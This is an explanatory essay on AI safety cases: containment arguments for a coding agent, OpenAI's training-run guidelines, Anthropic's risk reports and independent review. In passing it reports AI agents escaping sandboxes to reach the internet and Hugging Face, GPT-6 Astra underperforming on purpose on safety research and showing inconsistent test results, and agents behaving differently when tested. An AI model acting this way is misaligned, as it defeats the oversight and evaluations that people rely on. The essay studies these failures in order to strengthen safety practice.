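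Buhl and colleagues give an example in which risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. By the 3/*n* bound, a developer relying on experience alone would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event to show that the risk is lower. In their sketch of a safety case, they instead use tests of dangerous capabilities to argue that the system could not cause that much harm even if it tried. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software, after which the developer has to write a new case.

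This inability argument gets weaker as models improve. A developer could hardly make it about GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability after the model succeeded against AISI's simulated company network. Buhl and colleagues expected this, and wrote that safety cases for more dangerous systems would have to show that the safeguards work or that the system will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm.

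### A short case for the coding agent

Consider the claim that the coding agent will not act outside its authorized systems. As worded, it has no stated context and allows no failures, so it amounts to the every-input standard. A claim the developer might be able to support is that one checkpoint, working for the payments team with fixed tools and accounts over the next three months, will affect an unlisted system in fewer than one session in 100,000. The argument for this could have five premises:

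| Premise | Possible evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The list of authorized systems matches what their owners allow | Written approval from each owner | An owner approves a server without knowing that it also holds customer records |
| Every route to another system passes through the software that enforces the list | Network inspections and attacks by the developer's own security staff | One wrong setting opens another route |
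| That software refuses everything off the list | A mathematical proof, if the software is simple enough | The operating system underneath has a flaw |
| The agent rarely tries to leave the list | Scope tests, replays of real tasks and records of blocked attempts | The agent behaves better in tests than at work |
| Nothing important changes during the three months | Records of changes to the model, tools and permissions | Someone adds a tool without updating the case |

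A certificate can be part of such a case. Moon and Varshney's proof for an agent framework is the right kind of evidence that the software refuses unlisted actions, but it would not support the other premises. The table omits monitoring because monitoring supports a different claim, that someone would stop the agent before it did much damage.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that some route bypasses the enforcing software, and its tests show that the agent looks for a way out in at most one session in 1,000. If the agent always finds the route when it looks, the expected failure rate is 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000, which is five times the permitted rate. The developer could meet the claim by reducing the chance of an open route to 1%, or by showing that the agent looks for one in at most one session in 5,000. But the expected rate is an average, and if a route exists, the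 actual rate is much higher, because the agent can use the route in one session out of every 1,000 until someone closes it.

To support the figure of 1 in 5,000, the developer would need about 15,000 clean sessions, which is feasible. It is much harder to show that those sessions resemble the agent's real work and that the agent behaves the same way when it suspects a test. In an honest safety case for GPT-6 Astra, the developer would have to explain why the model did so well in OpenAI's hacking test and so badly in AISI's simulation.

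The premise that the agent rarely tries to leave is therefore the weakest, even though containment has arguably failed more visibly, with OpenAI's agents reaching the internet in both July and September. Engineers can search for an open route, close it and check that it is closed, but they have no equally direct way to find a tendency that the agent has not shown in tests.

How much this matters depends on the stage. A safety case for a training run can rest mainly on containment, since OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. Once an agent is released, the case has to rely more on the agent's own restraint, even though that is the hardest premise to support.

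### An argument for alignment itself

In 2025 Marie Buhl and colleagues at AISI sketched a safety case that relies mainly on alignment. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate, in which one copy of a model defends an answer, another looks for flaws, and a judge decides which has the better argument. This could let people judge work they could not check on their own, as long as flaws are easier to point out than to hide.

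The sketch rests on four claims:

1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest while people use it.
4. The setting can tolerate the occasional errors that remain.

The step from debating skill to honesty is the most doubtful, because a model can win a debate by persuading the judge of something false. The agent must also try a wide enough range of behaviour during training, because training cannot correct a strategy that the agent never tries. The AISI researchers presented these as open problems, so the sketch is a research plan, not a case that a developer could submit today. It shows how much a developer would have to establish to rule out something like GPT-6 Astra's quiet underperformance on safety research.

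### Criticism from safety engineers

Critics in safety engineering think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In established practice, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Work on frontier AI has instead concentrated on whether a finished model is safe to deploy.

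The difference affects what counts as evidence. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is considered safe partly because its makers reduced particular dangers through many earlier design decisions and can explain those decisions, not just because it did not crash in tests. For an AI model, the equivalent evidence might cover why the developer left certain material out of the training data, or whether it considered the risks of an architecture that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. A safety case of this kind for GPT-6 Astra would have had to discuss, before training began, the model's reported use of recurrent depth.

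They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published framework, no argument connects the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. A failed attack in a test might mean that the model cannot carry out the attack, that the testers gave it poor tools, or that it underperformed on purpose. The missing argument would have to rule out the last two explanations.

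Without this discipline, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision someone has already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development.

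Their historical argument would be stronger with good data on how well safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that little such evidence exists, although most practitioners consider the method effective. Still, the criticism of deployment-only cases fits what happened in July 2026. The grading errors occurred during training, and the agents broke into Hugging Face before anyone had to decide whether to release the prototype.

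### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Two months later, OpenAI applied the idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documents cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the evidence on alignment includes training data reviews, analysis of earlier runs and worst-case stress tests.

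The Indian Express reports that developers should also track how often a model recognizes a test and set blocking thresholds for it. A blocking threshold is a level agreed in advance at which work may not go ahead. For example, a developer might decide to stop a run if the model mentions being tested in more than 20% of its evaluations. Setting the limit before anyone sees the results makes a bad result harder to explain away. But such a threshold would miss awareness that the model does not put into words.

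The review process is designed to expose weak arguments. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, reports that a member of another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case and separately estimates the risk. The team that wants to train the model must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

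A veto is useful only if the people who hold it are willing to delay their own company's schedule. OpenAI tries to encourage this by holding the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management.

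Once a run has started, it pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This guards against unread alerts, which were not the problem in June. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the developer must start a plan to pause every run that depends on the case.

The developer should also be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model. IT之家 gives the examples of generating training data and grading other models. If the prototype from July had graded another model's work, its tolerance for shortcuts might have passed to that model, and the developer would need to find and remove the effect. After a serious incident, researchers should run experiments to identify the cause, and the company should publish its findings.

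OpenAI admits that this falls short of the standard in aviation or nuclear power. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. In November the company said it had introduced safety cases as a process, and Control Room already requires them for agents. A developer can require safety cases well before their arguments are as rigorous as those for a reactor.

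The guidelines bring safety cases into development, as Feakins and colleagues want, but cover only reinforcement learning. A safety case for a model's whole life would connect reinforcement learning with pretraining and release. A fault in a grader during training would then also count against the claim that customers can trust the finished agent.

thezvi thinks full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of its current practice but would still not make a sufficient case for a much more advanced system. He also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. In the case for the coding agent, those blocked attempts would be some of the best evidence about its weakest premise.

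### What Anthropic's risk ratings assert

Anthropic publishes similar arguments about models it has already trained or released. Each system card describes a new model or a group of related models, while periodic risk reports assess the company's models together. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the models in use that summer posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

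The rating covers only the risk of catastrophe, not how often the models misbehave. A model could delete a customer's files once a week and still deserve the rating if nothing it did was likely to lead to a catastrophe. The rating is also expressed in words, so readers cannot compare it with a numerical limit such as 1 in 10 million a year.

Anthropic again rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible, even though its staff used the model heavily. In support, it said it did not believe that the model had dangerous, coherent goals or could deceive people well enough to invalidate the evidence. It also cited internal monitoring, security controls and audits that look for hidden objectives.

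Later risk ratings rely partly on comparison with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates its alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, starts from the very low rating of Claude Fable 5 and argues that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new worrying alignment properties. This saves work and can be reasonable, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to the rating of Opus 5.

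A risk label can also stay the same while the estimated risk gradually rises. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's fuller wording, "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Several such increases could fit within "very low". In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

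The higher rating does not necessarily mean that Anthropic's models had become worse behaved. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model has a dangerous aim, a 1 in 100 chance that it could then hide its actions, and a 1 in 10 chance that the hidden actions would lead to a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 in a million. If a more capable model is ten times as likely to succeed in hiding its actions, the total rises to 1 in 100,000, even though the chance that it has a dangerous aim is the same. Giving models more important work could also raise the total, by making hidden actions more likely to lead to a catastrophe.

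The two documents also differ in scope. The July card assessed Opus 5, while the August report covered Anthropic's models more broadly, including Model 2, an internal model that the company does not plan to release. So Anthropic could consistently describe the risk from Opus 5 as very low and the overall risk as low.

The same report gives an example of a false premise. In May 2025, Anthropic began to deploy models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on traffic through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. This was a gap in protection against misuse, not misalignment, but a safety case about either can fail if it relies on a classifier's test results and nobody has checked that the classifier runs everywhere the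 case assumes.

### Who checks the argument?

A developer has a strong interest in accepting its own case, so the choice of reviewer matters. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report in 2025, alongside an internal review team. In 2026 it examined part of the next report, with access to some unpublished material from Anthropic. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report does not adequately support this claim.

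METR's verdict means that the argument did not justify the rating, not that the risk was high. A reviewer of a safety case should find out whether the argument justifies the rating. The verdict applied only to automated research, so it neither confirmed nor refuted the rating for misalignment.

Anthropic decides when to get such a review, subject to its own policy. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The Trust had not requested one for the August report, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers how to select reviewers and what access they get. These rules are useful, but Anthropic can change them.

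OpenAI's guidelines would open the safety case to the company's Safety and Security Committee and give auditors enough access to check whether the case is valid. Auditors need this access because a reviewer who sees only the finished document can find a gap in the reasoning, but would probably not discover that a classifier was switched off or that a test was left out.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, could check such facts as they change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving them continuing access to internal systems, training processes and safety practices, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In their pilot review of OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a monitoring weakness that would have undermined any safety case that relied on the monitor, which shows why embedded evaluators could help.

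Access alone does not give evaluators the power to stop a run. They also depend on staff willing to tell them what is going wrong. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for its major launches until he resigned in late 2026. In his resignation essay, quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argues that the industry needs to look beyond specific rules and laws to its culture. His role in producing those reports makes this a serious warning about safety that exists only on paper.

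### Which requirements are binding?

Most of these checks are voluntary:

| Requirement | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases for training | Company policy, still under development |
| Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports | Company policy |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledges and agreements with individual companies |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Law |
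| EU AI Act | Law, with a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply |
| Proof of adequate safeguards before each capability threshold | Proposal |

A company can make a pledge enforceable by putting it into a contract, but usually only the parties to the contract can enforce it. Laws give the public more protection. California's act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that explains how its practices fit the California act and the European code. These laws make developers disclose much of the material that a safety case would need, but a published framework is a general policy and does not show that a particular model is safe.

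California has since gone further. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that create the first state framework for independent AI auditing, according to the newsletter article *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*. The article criticizes the wider push for audits and embedded evaluators on the grounds that they concern how companies are organized, while the July incident resulted from engineering decisions about sandboxes and how the evaluation was run. That would be a fair criticism of an audit that only checked paperwork, but an auditor of a proper safety case would have to examine the sandbox because the safety argument would depend on it.

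OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would require something like a safety case before a developer passes each capability threshold, with the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls for shared standards so that more careful companies are not at a disadvantage.

The proposal also requires a way to tell when a model has reached a threshold. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Developers can calculate perplexity with little compute, and it falls fairly steadily as pretraining improves.

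But perplexity misses some of the improvements that matter most for agents. Jakub Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare. A company could keep its model's perplexity above the limit and still make the model a much more capable agent through reinforcement learning. OpenAI published its models' scores to encourage a common measure, but the scores come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

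OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. It also accepts that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. One of those details is who makes that judgement. A developer that both wrote the safety case and decided whether it was good enough would face no more outside control than it does now.
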